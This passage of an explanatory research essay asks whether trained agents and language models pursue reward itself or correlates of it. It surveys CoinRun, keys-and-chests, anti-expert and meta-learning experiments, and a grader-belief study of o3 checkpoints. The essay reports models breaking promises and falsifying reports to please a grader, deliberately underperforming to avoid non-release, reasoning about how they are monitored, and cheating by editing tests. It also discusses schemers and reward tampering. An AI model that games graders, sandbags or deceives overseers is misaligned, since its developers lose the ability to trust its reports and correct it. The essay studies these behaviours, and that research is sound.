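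The probable reason is how the network receives color. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green grid would choose a green line, while one that used the red grid would choose the yellow gem. On a black background, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split about evenly, although many had no strong preference.

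These results fit both accounts of what the agents wanted. Differences in how the agents learned to recognize the rewarded object could lead reward-seekers to form different expectations about reward, and correlate-followers to become attached to different colors. The lack of feedback explains a reward-seeker's mistakes more fully here than in any of the other games.

### Surplus keys

The excuse that a reward-seeker could not have known what earned reward is weakest for the agent that collected keys and opened chests. In training, opening a chest always gave reward and picking up a key never did. The test changed the numbers of keys and chests but not this rule, so a reward-seeker had nothing new to find out. The agent also had a kind of feedback, because a key disappeared from the inventory picture each time a chest opened.

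A planner would sometimes fetch several keys before opening a chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this can be worthwhile if it delays the next chest only slightly and speeds up the later ones enough. To find the best possible return in their version, they compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, or 10 keys and 3 chests. But no planner would go out of its way for more keys than there are chests, so the researchers treat an agent carrying more than three keys in a level with three chests as a sign that it values keys too highly.

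How much reward an agent loses by collecting surplus keys depends on when the episode ends. Koch and colleagues give the discount factor for their game, 0.999, but no rule for ending an episode. If the agent has plenty of time, a 40-step detour before the last chest lowers the value of that chest by about 4 percent. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the episode ends after 128 steps, or sooner if the agent has opened as many chests as the available keys and chests allow. A long detour there could leave the agent too little time to open one of the chests.

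If opening the last chest ends the game, an agent that values keys for their own sake should collect them all before it opens that chest. The agent in the original game did this, but a simple habit of fetching every key in sight before going to a chest would produce the same order.

The best defense of the reward-seeking account is that the agent aimed at reward but had learned a habit for getting it that took little computation. Every key was useful in training, so the agent could do well by always fetching keys, without comparing the number of keys with the number of chests. In the test, the habit often lost the agent only a few percent of one chest's reward. Even a capable planner might accept that loss to avoid recalculating.

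The defense is less convincing for the runs in which the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory. Reaching for those pictures had never brought reward and could not help the agent open anything. Meanwhile, it left a chest unopened and missed all the reward it could still have earned. An agent that weighed its habits against expected reward should have given this one up, though the network could also have mistaken the pictures for real keys.

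Shah and colleagues found similar behavior in another game. Their agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys one monster on contact and is then used up. In a 200-step test, an agent trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting many extra shields even after all the monsters were gone, while an agent trained in 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples. Both agents were trained with the same rewards. The second probably behaved differently because its longer episodes gave it more practice playing without monsters.

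The training remedy for surplus keys supports the same conclusion. In ordinary training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents valued keys too highly until about 10 percent of the training levels had more keys than chests. Levels with surplus keys give an agent no new information about what is rewarded, unlike levels with a moved coin, which separate the coin from the end of the level. If surplus-key levels change the agent's behavior anyway, its problem was probably a habit or a lack of planning skill, not a false belief about where reward comes from.

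A person who read the training record would see that keys never gave reward, but the network did not necessarily learn this. PPO also reinforces actions that raise the critic's forecast of total future reward, so picking up a key could push the policy toward keys much as a direct reward would. To make that forecast, the critic does not need to distinguish events that give reward from events that lead to it. A network trained this way could seek reward, in some loose sense, and still treat keys as a source of it. But that error would have formed in training, where rewards were available, so the lack of feedback during the test would not be its cause.

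The ratings in the table are judgments about each behavior on its own. "Fixed guess" means a reward-seeker that acts on one expectation and cannot revise it.

| Experiment | Clue available | What a planning reward-seeker would do | What the agent did | How strongly this counts against reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, passing the coin | The coin and the end had predicted reward equally well | Take the coin first or try the end first, depending on its beliefs | Generally ran past the coin | Weakly |
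| CoinRun, at the end wall | The episode continues | Turn back for the coin | Stayed at the wall in the recorded cases | Strongly against a planner, weakly against a fixed guess |
| Cheese always in the corner | The episode continues at the corner | Go on to the cheese | Went to the corner; in the simplified version, often failed to get the cheese at all | Moderately against a planner, weakly against a fixed guess |
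| Cheese anywhere in the five-by-five block | An empty corner had not paid in training | Go to the cheese | Reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of runs with a fork | Moderately |
| Yellow gem or red line | None that favors either object | Guess | Chose the gem 89 percent of the time | Hardly at all |
| Keys and chests | Chests had always paid and keys never had | Collect only the keys it needs and open the chests | Collected all the keys before the last chest, and occasionally chased the inventory pictures | Strongly against a planner, moderately against an agent with learned habits |

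## Tests in which the agent can see whether it is being rewarded

An agent that seeks reward but gets no feedback may act just like one that pursues something correlated with reward. A better test would give the agent its reward as an input, along with enough memory to act on it. One existing experiment comes close to this, although the researchers trained the agent for a different purpose.

### Following the wrong partner

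In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent to learn by watching a partner. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and earns reward by visiting colored spheres in a cyclic order, which it doesn't know at the start. The first sphere it enters always gives +1. After that, the correct next sphere gives +1 and a wrong one gives −1. In training, a scripted partner visited the spheres in the correct order and vanished from view at random moments. The agent learned to follow the partner and then to repeat the route alone.

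Shah and colleagues later paired this agent with an "anti-expert," a partner that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They used five spheres and ran each type of partner with 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and scored far below the total of 0 or 1 that it would usually have earned by standing still or acting at random.

The agent had what it needed to notice the problem. Its network receives the previous step's reward and the readings from a distance sensor, and it has a memory of 512 units. The memory works, because the agent can repeat a route long after the partner has gone. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's post about the experiment, confirms that the agent could observe its negative reward.

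The agent could have done better without working out the whole order. When it visits a wrong sphere, that sphere becomes a new starting point. The agent is rewarded for following the order in either direction, so two of the other four spheres are then correct, and a random choice among the four would be right half the time. If the agent had just avoided the sphere that the anti-expert was heading for, two of the remaining three would have been correct.

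Bhoopchand and colleagues recorded an even clearer case, though only in a single episode. The partner followed a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent had already earned reward on the correct route, so it had no need to explore, but it followed the partner anyway. In another episode, the partner took a wrong route and disappeared halfway through, and the agent kept repeating that route on its own.

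A lack of feedback cannot explain any of this behavior, so if the agent did seek reward, something else must have kept it from acting on the penalties.

### What the agent's training required

An agent can receive an input without having learned to use it. In training, the partner was always nearly perfect, so the agent never gained by abandoning it. For this reason, Bhoopchand and colleagues call the failure unsurprising. The agent may have received some penalties when it misremembered a route after the partner vanished, but these would have taught it little about when to distrust a partner. The researchers also trained the network to predict the partner's position, which encouraged it to pay attention to the partner.

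The same kind of agent can learn to use its reward. In a small, flat world with four spheres, it first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the route, and finally to manage without the partner. By the end, it was trying possible orders for visiting the spheres, using the results to find the correct one, and completing it more efficiently than the partner did. Finding a correct order by trial and error takes fairly few attempts with four spheres, where one in three possible orders is rewarded, compared with one in twelve with five spheres.

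Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learns from others, so they prevented this last phase in their main agent. They made its training worlds harder as it improved, so that following a partner continued to bring more reward than experimenting alone. Shah and colleagues tested this main agent, whose training had therefore discouraged experimenting alone, the skill it needed when the partner was wrong.

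The network's internal activity also provides a little evidence. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a memory unit that became active whenever the agent was in a sphere, whatever reward it received there. The network apparently represented visits separately from reward, but other units may still have tracked reward.

The anti-expert test is strong evidence against a reward-seeker that understands its reward input and plans to increase it, but weaker evidence against one that learned to expect reward from following a partner and never learned to revise that expectation. A more informative test would pair the anti-expert with the agent from the small world, after that agent had learned to experiment. If the agent still followed the anti-expert and incurred penalties, an inability to learn from reward would be a much less plausible explanation.

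### Feedback through further training

Another way to provide feedback is to keep training the agent while it acts. Shah and colleagues did this in a 10-by-10 grid with up to 10 trees, where the agent earns +1 for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. With $n$ trees left, the chance that a new one appears at a given step is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

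The chance that a new tree grows is about 29 percent with nine trees, 9 percent with one tree, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

The agent ran in 256 copies of the grid, with no resets and no separation between training and testing. At first it rarely chopped anything. As it improved, it cleared most of the grids and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop mainly when at least seven trees were standing, and the trees and the reward recovered. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, and the agent destroyed all the trees and never recovered.

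Reward clearly changed the agent's behavior here, but through the training algorithm. The policy's input was only a map of the grid. Continued updates tend to push any policy toward behavior that earns more reward, whatever the policy pursued before. The coin agent would probably have learned to collect moved coins too if its training had continued on levels with them. The recovery therefore does not show that the policy sought reward. The deforestation is not good evidence against reward-seeking either, because better chopping had always increased the reward until the trees ran short.

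To learn what a policy is pursuing, experimenters need to keep its parameters fixed and give it the reward as an input. They also need to have first trained the agent in settings where using that input increased its reward.

### Agents that learn from the rewards they observe

Researchers have known how to train such agents since 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman, Chen and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, meaning one with memory, that receives the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and a signal when an episode ends. The agent keeps its memory across several episodes of one task, then moves on to another task. The training algorithm changes the network's parameters slowly, over many tasks, and within a task the agent adapts only through its memory.

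Training encourages this adaptation because it aims to maximize the total return over all $K$ episodes of a task:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)}\right],$$

where $G^{(k)}$ is the return in episode $k$. As the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent needs to explore quickly so that it can earn more in later episodes. An unrewarded first attempt can be worthwhile if it shows the agent where to go next. Duan and colleagues tested trained agents on new tasks and found that they performed almost as well as human-designed algorithms with guarantees of optimality.

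Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used a task based on the psychologist Harry Harlow's work that is closer to the coin problem. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (2023) describes one version. Two objects appear repeatedly in random order, and the agent earns reward for picking one and for ignoring the other. Each episode uses two new objects, so the agent can learn which one to pick only from its rewards. One presentation is enough to learn this. An agent that picks the first object and gets nothing should ignore it from then on and pick the other.

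A later system, *METTA* (2026), gives an agent a longer memory and tests it on harder tasks, the simulated robot tasks in Meta-World. The agent improved over a few episodes of practice and could adapt to types of task it had not seen in training. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the best choices in the test were the opposite of those in training. The agents still improved from the rewards they observed. An agent that can do this should be able to stop going to the end of a CoinRun level if it gets no reward there.

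### Language models that see their scores

Song and colleagues also tested whether language models can improve from scores in their prompts. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, the researchers added the solution to the prompt, along with a score from 0 to 3 for each step. The scores came from the same model, GPT-4.1, under a different prompt. Given 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, the model solved 90 percent of them at least once. Choosing the best of many independent attempts solved 49 percent, even though the researchers used the true answers to choose. Performance fell when they replaced all the scores with zeros.

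Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They had a model repeat programming problems and text-based science tasks, with its previous attempts in the prompt. They labeled the attempts with true, inverted or random rewards, or left them unlabeled. Including previous attempts improved the model's performance by nearly the same amount in all four cases. Inverted rewards made it only slightly worse on the programming problems.

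Kwon and colleagues then tested six models on 60 programming problems, changing only the rewards shown with the attempts in the prompt. The attempts with true rewards improved performance in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. True rewards worked better than both random and inverted rewards in only 14 of those combinations.

The rewards did affect the models' outputs. One model mostly copied what it had seen in the prompt, but a high reward made a program slightly more likely to reappear, and a low reward made it slightly less likely. The largest effect of a reward on a program's log-probability was only about 14 percent of the effect of including the worst program in the prompt. Moving the best program to the end of the prompt also had a larger effect than its reward, increasing the share of outputs that repeated it from 3.0 percent to 13.2 percent.

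The two studies used different models and instructions, which may explain why their results differ. In the version that reached 90 percent, Song and colleagues alternately told the model to try something new and to build on its highest-scoring attempts. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models and do not rule out stronger effects with larger models, other prompts or special training.

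### Using reward without wanting it

Even if an agent clearly learns from the rewards it observes, it may not want reward. Suppose an agent wants the coin but is in a level too dark to see it. If a display shows a reward of 10 when the agent touches something, the agent can conclude that it has found the coin. It would be using the display to get information about the coin.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues asked a model to write abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, and scored each attempt by how much of the real abstract's wording it recovered. The model kept improving for 200 attempts. It could not have known the real wording, so it needed the scores to improve, whether its goal was a high score or just the correct abstract.

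Harlow's task has the same ambiguity. An agent might want reward, or it might want to pick the correct object and use the reward to identify it. Training cannot favor one of these goals over the other, just as it could not favor reaching the coin over reaching the end of the level.

Two changes would make the test more informative. Experimenters could keep the coin in plain sight, so that the display adds no information about where it is. They could also make the displayed number differ from the actual reward.

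### A crossed test

Such a test could use levels like those in CoinRun, except that touching an object would end only the current round. The agent would play ten rounds of each level under the same payment rule and keep its memory throughout. Each image would come with a number on a display. The network need not be large, since *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) studied agents of this kind with a memory of only 48 units.

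The agent would also need a second source of information about payment. Its parameters are fixed during the test, so the actual payment can influence its behavior only through its inputs. If the display were its only source, an agent that wanted actual payment would have to trust the display and would behave just like one that wanted a high number. A lamp could solve this problem by lighting up at the end of any round in which the agent was really paid. (With a language model, experimenters can instead change what it believes is rewarded.)

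Training would mix two kinds of levels:

- Search levels contain a gem and a star. Only one of them pays, and which one changes from episode to episode. The agent has to use its rewards to find out.
- Coin levels contain a coin at the right-hand end, which always pays, and a gem elsewhere, which never does. As in the original game, the agent could learn to pursue the coin, the end of the level or the reward.

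The display and the lamp would both be accurate throughout training. Search levels should also be common enough for the agent to learn from them, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that training may fail to teach a behavior that rarely affects the return.

The experimenters would first check that the agent switches objects in new search levels after an unrewarded round. The anti-expert experiment had no such check. An agent that passes can use reward as feedback, and the experimenters can then test it on altered coin levels. These would vary three things independently: whether the coin is at the end or elsewhere, whether the coin or the gem gives reward, and whether the coin or the gem raises the displayed number. The lamp would always show the actual reward.

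The table gives the predicted destination in the later rounds, after the agent has had time to try the alternatives.

| Coin's position | What actually pays | What raises the displayed number | Coin-seeker | Correlate-follower | Seeker of actual payment | Seeker of the displayed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Coin | Coin | Coin | End | Coin | Coin |
| Moved | Coin | Coin | Coin | End | Coin | Coin |
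| Moved | Gem | Gem | Coin | End | Gem | Gem |
| Moved | Coin | Gem | Coin | End | Coin | Gem |
| Moved | Gem | Coin | Coin | End | Gem | Coin |

The other three combinations are the same as the last three rows, except that the coin stays at the end, where an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that follows the correlate go to the same place.

No single row separates all four agents, but the last two rows together do. Suppose the gem gives reward and the coin raises the number. An agent that wants actual reward might try the end first, then the coin, which raises the number but leaves the lamp dark. It would then try the gem, see the lamp light up, and keep returning to the gem. An agent that wants a high number would stay with the coin, and so would a coin-seeker. If the experimenters then swapped the roles of the gem and the coin, the number-seeker would move to the gem while the coin-seeker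 would still choose the coin.

Repeated rounds would now be informative, because the agent could learn from each one. Suppose a reward-seeker has a 50 percent chance of ceasing to go to the end of the level after each unrewarded round. It would have only about a 3 percent chance of still going there after five. If a correlate-follower has a 96 percent chance of going to the end in each round, it would do so in all five about 82 percent of the time. Seeing an agent go to the end in all five rounds would lower a 20 percent probability of reward-seeking to about 1 percent.

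A control agent would have the same training but no display or lamp. It might learn to alternate between objects just because this works fairly well in the search levels. If it also moved from the end to the gem in the test, the main agent's move to the gem would not be good evidence of reward-seeking.

The clearest evidence that an agent follows a correlate of reward would be that it uses its rewards in search levels but keeps running to the end in coin levels. The search levels would show that it can learn from feedback, so inability would be a weak explanation for what it does in coin levels. The result would still apply only to coin levels, since an agent may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another.

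Evidence that an agent wants reward would be harder to interpret. An agent that follows the lamp might want reward, or it might just want the lamp to light up. Experimenters could train it with several signals of reward and see whether it follows whichever one is accurate, but they could not rule out every explanation of this kind. The agent might also rely on the display more than the lamp because the display responds sooner. Experimenters could test this by training some agents with a delayed display and an immediate lamp.

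A simple learned rule, such as repeating whatever was rewarded last time and otherwise trying something else, could also produce similar results. To see how far the behavior extends, experimenters could add a floor plate that raises the displayed number without any object, and place it on the agent's path so that the agent finds it by accident. An agent that seeks a high number should return to the plate, while an agent with a rule only about objects might ignore it.

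### Which parts researchers have tried

Several teams have moved the coin, but their policies did not receive reward as an input. In Shah and colleagues' anti-expert experiment, the agent had memory and could observe its reward, and following a correlate of reward led to penalties. However, the observed reward was always accurate, and the experiment had no control agent that could not observe it. Duan, Wang and their colleagues trained agents on tasks in which the source of reward changes, but they measured how well the agents adapted, not which of two signals the agents would pursue if the signals conflicted.

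Kwon and colleagues came closest to testing a false display. Their inverted rewards correspond to the rows in which the displayed number and the actual reward favor different objects, and their prompts without rewards served as a control. The models mostly ignored the inversion, which is evidence against a strong drive to raise the displayed number in those tasks. But the models could also judge the programs directly, and the researchers had not first shown that the models could learn from accurate rewards. None of these experiments showed that an agent had learned to use its reward and then gave it a display that favored one object while the actual reward came from another.

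## Tests that change what the agent believes is rewarded

Experimenters can also get around the lack of feedback by changing what the agent expects to be rewarded, then watching what it does without giving it any reward. A reward-seeker should change its behavior immediately, while a correlate-follower should carry on as before. Psychologists have used a similar test on rats for more than forty years.

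### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away and gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats got the pellets and the injections at separate times. The first group came to eat fewer pellets. Both groups then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

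No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing led to something nauseating. The averse rats must have combined two things they already knew, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets make them ill. A rat that pressed purely from habit would have had no reason to slow down. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

Delivering the food during the test would hide the difference. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that learned to avoid the pellets but, in the unrewarded test, still pressed as often as other rats. When pressing produced pellets again, the averse rats pressed less. Someone who ran only the rewarded test would have wrongly concluded that these rats had been pressing because they valued the food.

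The result can also depend on how much training an animal has had. According to *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats usually respond to devaluation early in training, but less so as training continues and their behavior becomes habitual. An agent might therefore learn a behavior because of its outcome and later repeat it regardless of the outcome.

Experimenters can test for reward-seeking by changing which behavior the agent expects to bring reward, for example by convincing it that collecting a gem now brings reward instead of collecting a coin. Devaluation, by contrast, changes how much an animal wants an outcome.

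### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested language models by changing what the models believed was rewarded. They begin with the coin agent, a famous example of the right output for the wrong reason, and ask whether a language model might similarly learn to follow its grader instead of doing what its developers intend.

They train the model further on invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos, that describe a world where some false claim is true. Each set contains about 4,600 documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but do not show AI models acting on this information, because a model might simply imitate such examples.

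A simpler test states the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In one evaluation, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model tested came from late in the training of OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it responds. It answered 4. But a capable model may not believe the prompt, or may recognize that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so a reward-seeker can look loyal to users.

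Changing a single belief is not enough either. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions.

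They therefore set the grader against another party whose preference is the opposite. They train two copies of the same model, with the two preferences swapped in the second copy. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other party, $f$ a behavior and $\neg f$ its opposite, the grader gap is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often a copy shows behavior $f$. The first copy believes that the grader wants $f$ and the other party does not, and the second believes the reverse.

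For example, let $f$ be breaking a promise to finish a task. When the late o3 model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87 percent of the time. When the preferences were swapped, it did so 9 percent of the time. The gap is $0.87 - 0.09 = 0.78$. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about 0, and one that always followed the leadership would have a gap of −1.

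If a behavior is very common or very rare, its rate has little room to change, so for most comparisons Højmark and colleagues convert each rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before subtracting. On this scale, the 78-point gap is about 4.2. A rise from 50 to 60 percent is 0.4, and a rise from 1 to 11 percent is 2.5.

### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities. None had received safety training. The parties were the grader, users of language models in general, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional European law. The behaviors were three coding style choices with no correct answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops when one occurs. They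 trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of party pair, behavior and direction.

The average gap in the grader's favor over 14 coding evaluations grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, against each of the three opposing parties. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 in each case. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoint had not just become more obedient to whichever party the documents described.

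The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the task with the promise. But on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, there was only a 17 percent chance that the gap between the grader and users had grown. All of this evidence comes from one training run.

In the promise task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. The late checkpoint's gap was 78 points. A second task, in which the model can falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

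The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it much more dishonest than usual. Most of the gap came from the opposite belief, which made it far more honest. Both of the early checkpoint's rates were well below its usual rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents brought honesty to mind in both conditions.

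This trend is the opposite of the one usually seen in rats, whose behavior depends less on the outcome as they practice. But the rats practiced one response, while language models train on many different tasks. The result fits the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that training on varied tasks favors a general habit of reasoning about reward, but a single run is not enough to test it.

An earlier study of the same training run supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the model increasingly reasoned in writing about how its tasks were scored or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of answers that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though the run included no alignment tasks. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

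These findings describe o3 before its safety training. In a version of the report-falsification task, OpenAI found that misbehavior fell from 95.2 percent at the late checkpoint to 0.7 percent in the released model, and reasoning about scoring or monitoring fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the released model behaved well for better reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

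### Models with known loyalties

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One learned to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For example, when the behavior was writing comprehensions, the grader-pleasing model's gap between the grader and users was 81 points in the grader's favor.

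On the other three evaluations, the method identified the model loyal to the grader and the one loyal to the leadership, but the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader over users on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its loyalty least well. That version still sided with users more than the original did on all four evaluations. The method was therefore more reliable at detecting a change in loyalty than at identifying which party a model favored most.

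A second check used two models trained by a different group, the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Redwood had used reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests that grade them. On short Python problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points for comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. The gap for the other model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matches Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi less. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why they now wrote code in the grader's preferred style.

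The checks also indicate that training on documents changes more than the intended belief. The three loyal models sided with their own party in about 70 percent of separate test cases before the training and in only 37 to 46 percent afterward, although they still favored that party over the others. After both trained on the documents, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited its tests no more often than the original did, though it still cheated more often in other ways. These side effects weaken any inference from the altered copies back to the original model.

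### Other explanations for the gap

When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the documents about equally well, but the late one mentioned them more often while working, so better recall during the task might be the only reason it seems more responsive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opposing party. However, on each of the ten evaluations added for o3, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison relies on a small and unusual sample.

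Another possibility is that the late checkpoint found some documents easier to believe. In an online discussion of the study, a commenter noted that it is odd to believe a company's leadership has a strict policy on quotation marks. After much training on coding tasks, a model may find it more plausible that a grader cares about style than that a chief executive does. To check this, Højmark and colleagues asked the models to rate how realistic the documents seemed. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all parties, with no clear advantage for the grader. They call this weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not reflect how far training on the documents changed its beliefs. The honesty test is less open to the objection about believability, since a company's leadership could quite plausibly want honesty.

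The same commenter expected that enough safety training might make a model favor its developers, but pointed out that gpt-oss-120b tended to favor the grader despite its safety training. The commenter also noted that the published examples of the models' reasoning were cherry-picked, as the paper states. The main results come from counting behavior over many runs, so they don't depend on those examples.

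Another commenter asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust their training documents. A researcher who worked on the study replied that false documents might stop working on more capable models, which will be better at examining their own beliefs and noticing claims that don't fit. The researcher added that the technique benefits from how little training has so far pushed models to resist it, and that current models could probably learn to notice false facts. A small gap in a future model might therefore mean only that the model did not believe the documents.

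A model might also believe the documents but doubt that anyone is grading it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that always act as if they are in training from systems that do so only when training seems likely. The second kind could show a small gap in an ordinary conversation and a large one on a task that resembles its training.

### Wanting approval or needing it

A large grader gap does not indicate whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

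Redwood Research uses "fitness-seekers" for AI systems that aim at being selected by training, or at something closely tied to it. Besides the usual reward-seeker, which wants a high reward for the whole episode, two kinds are relevant here:

- A system might want a high return on its current action alone. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode, which makes that return equal to the reward for the episode. This system would then behave just like an ordinary reward-seeker.
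- A system might want influence over what AI does once it is in use, even at the cost of reward. It would please the grader as long as high scores helped it survive training.

Both would pass the test with a large gap. So would a schemer, which seeks influence in order to pursue some further long-term goal.

Redwood Research also describes an assistant that wants to help but learned in training to think users want whatever is rewarded. The contrastive design might not expose this mistake, even though its documents describe users who want the opposite of what the grader rewards. The "users" in the study are the worldwide community of people who program with language models. The assistant might accept that this community prefers loops and still think the person it is helping wants code that scores well.

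An "honest test" could distinguish some of these motives. Developers would truthfully offer a system full control of its own training on an isolated computer. An ordinary reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers would then refuse to release it, while a system that wants influence should hold back. But Redwood Research warns that a reward-seeker might disbelieve the offer and hold back too.

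One of OpenAI's evaluations creates a similar conflict with a question-and-answer test in which a model learns that a high score will prevent its release. The final version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8 percent of runs, compared with 1.7 percent for the late checkpoint. OpenAI thinks the consequences for release were at least part of the reason. A model that wanted only a high score on the test would have had no reason to underperform. But o3 might have suspected that the real grader was scoring something else, so the result does not prove that it wanted influence.

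Experimenters could also create this conflict with false documents, training one copy of a model to believe that high scorers are released and another to believe that they are retired. An ordinary reward-seeker would aim for a high score either way, while a system seeking influence would do so only if it believed that high scorers are released.

### What would change Turner's mind

A published result must meet three conditions to count against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly pursue reward.

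| Turner's condition | What Højmark and colleagues found | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Given a clear choice, the system takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks | Most tests concern coding style, which does not force this choice | No |
| The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximize reward | The grader gap grew during an ordinary training run | Largely |
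| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward | The models followed the grader's supposed preferences but did not try to change their scores | No |

The promise task comes closest to the first condition. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept the promise 91 percent of the time, even though it needed the forbidden tool to finish. This looks like giving up the task for reward, but a model can also keep a promise because it cares about honesty, and the early checkpoint kept it 76 percent of the time. Two honesty tasks also fall well short of the variety Turner asks for. The 87 percent figure from the opposite condition doesn't involve a choice between finishing the task and getting reward, because the grader supposedly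 rewarded finishing the task.

The third condition excludes most of what people call reward hacking. A model that deceives a supervisor to finish its work has not deceived the process that assigns its reward. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even after training meant to lead it gradually toward doing so.

Turner made a second, stricter prediction about where such behavior would come from. To count against it, a result would have to meet the first three conditions and show that the system had not just learned the idea of reward-seeking AI from its training text. Researchers could show this by repeating the result in a model trained on no text about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype, or by tracing the behavior to reinforcement learning alone. Højmark and colleagues did none of these. Their comparison of checkpoints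 suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency to follow the grader, but it can't show that the tendency would have appeared in a model trained on no text about graders.

The study is compatible with Turner's prediction because it tests for reward-seeking only in the looser sense of acting on beliefs about the grader.

### Why the coin agent cannot take this test

The coin agent can't read documents, and nothing suggests that it has beliefs about a grader that they could change. Experimenters could train it further on levels where a gem is rewarded instead of the coin, but that would directly reinforce going to the gem, so a correlate-follower would learn to go there too. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by changing the value of the food without retraining the rats on the lever.

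Retraining only the critic's final layer, so that it no longer predicted reward at the end of the level, would not help either. The policy does not use the critic's predictions, so the agent would run right exactly as before.

Editing the policy's internal activity might work better. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found activity in its model Claude Fable 5 that represents the grader. Suppressing it lowered the model's reward in training and changed its behavior, though mostly in style and presentation. Mini and colleagues changed where the maze agent's network represented the cheese as being. To test the coin agent for reward-seeking this way, researchers would need to find activity that represents expected reward separately from the coin and the end of the level, and nobody has shown that the agent's policy contains any.

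Experimenters could run a version of the test without documents on an agent that has memory and receives its reward as an input. In the crossed test described earlier, they could let the agent discover that the gem gives reward, then switch off the display and the lamp and see whether it still goes to the gem. This would not work with the coin agent, which has no memory to store that discovery.
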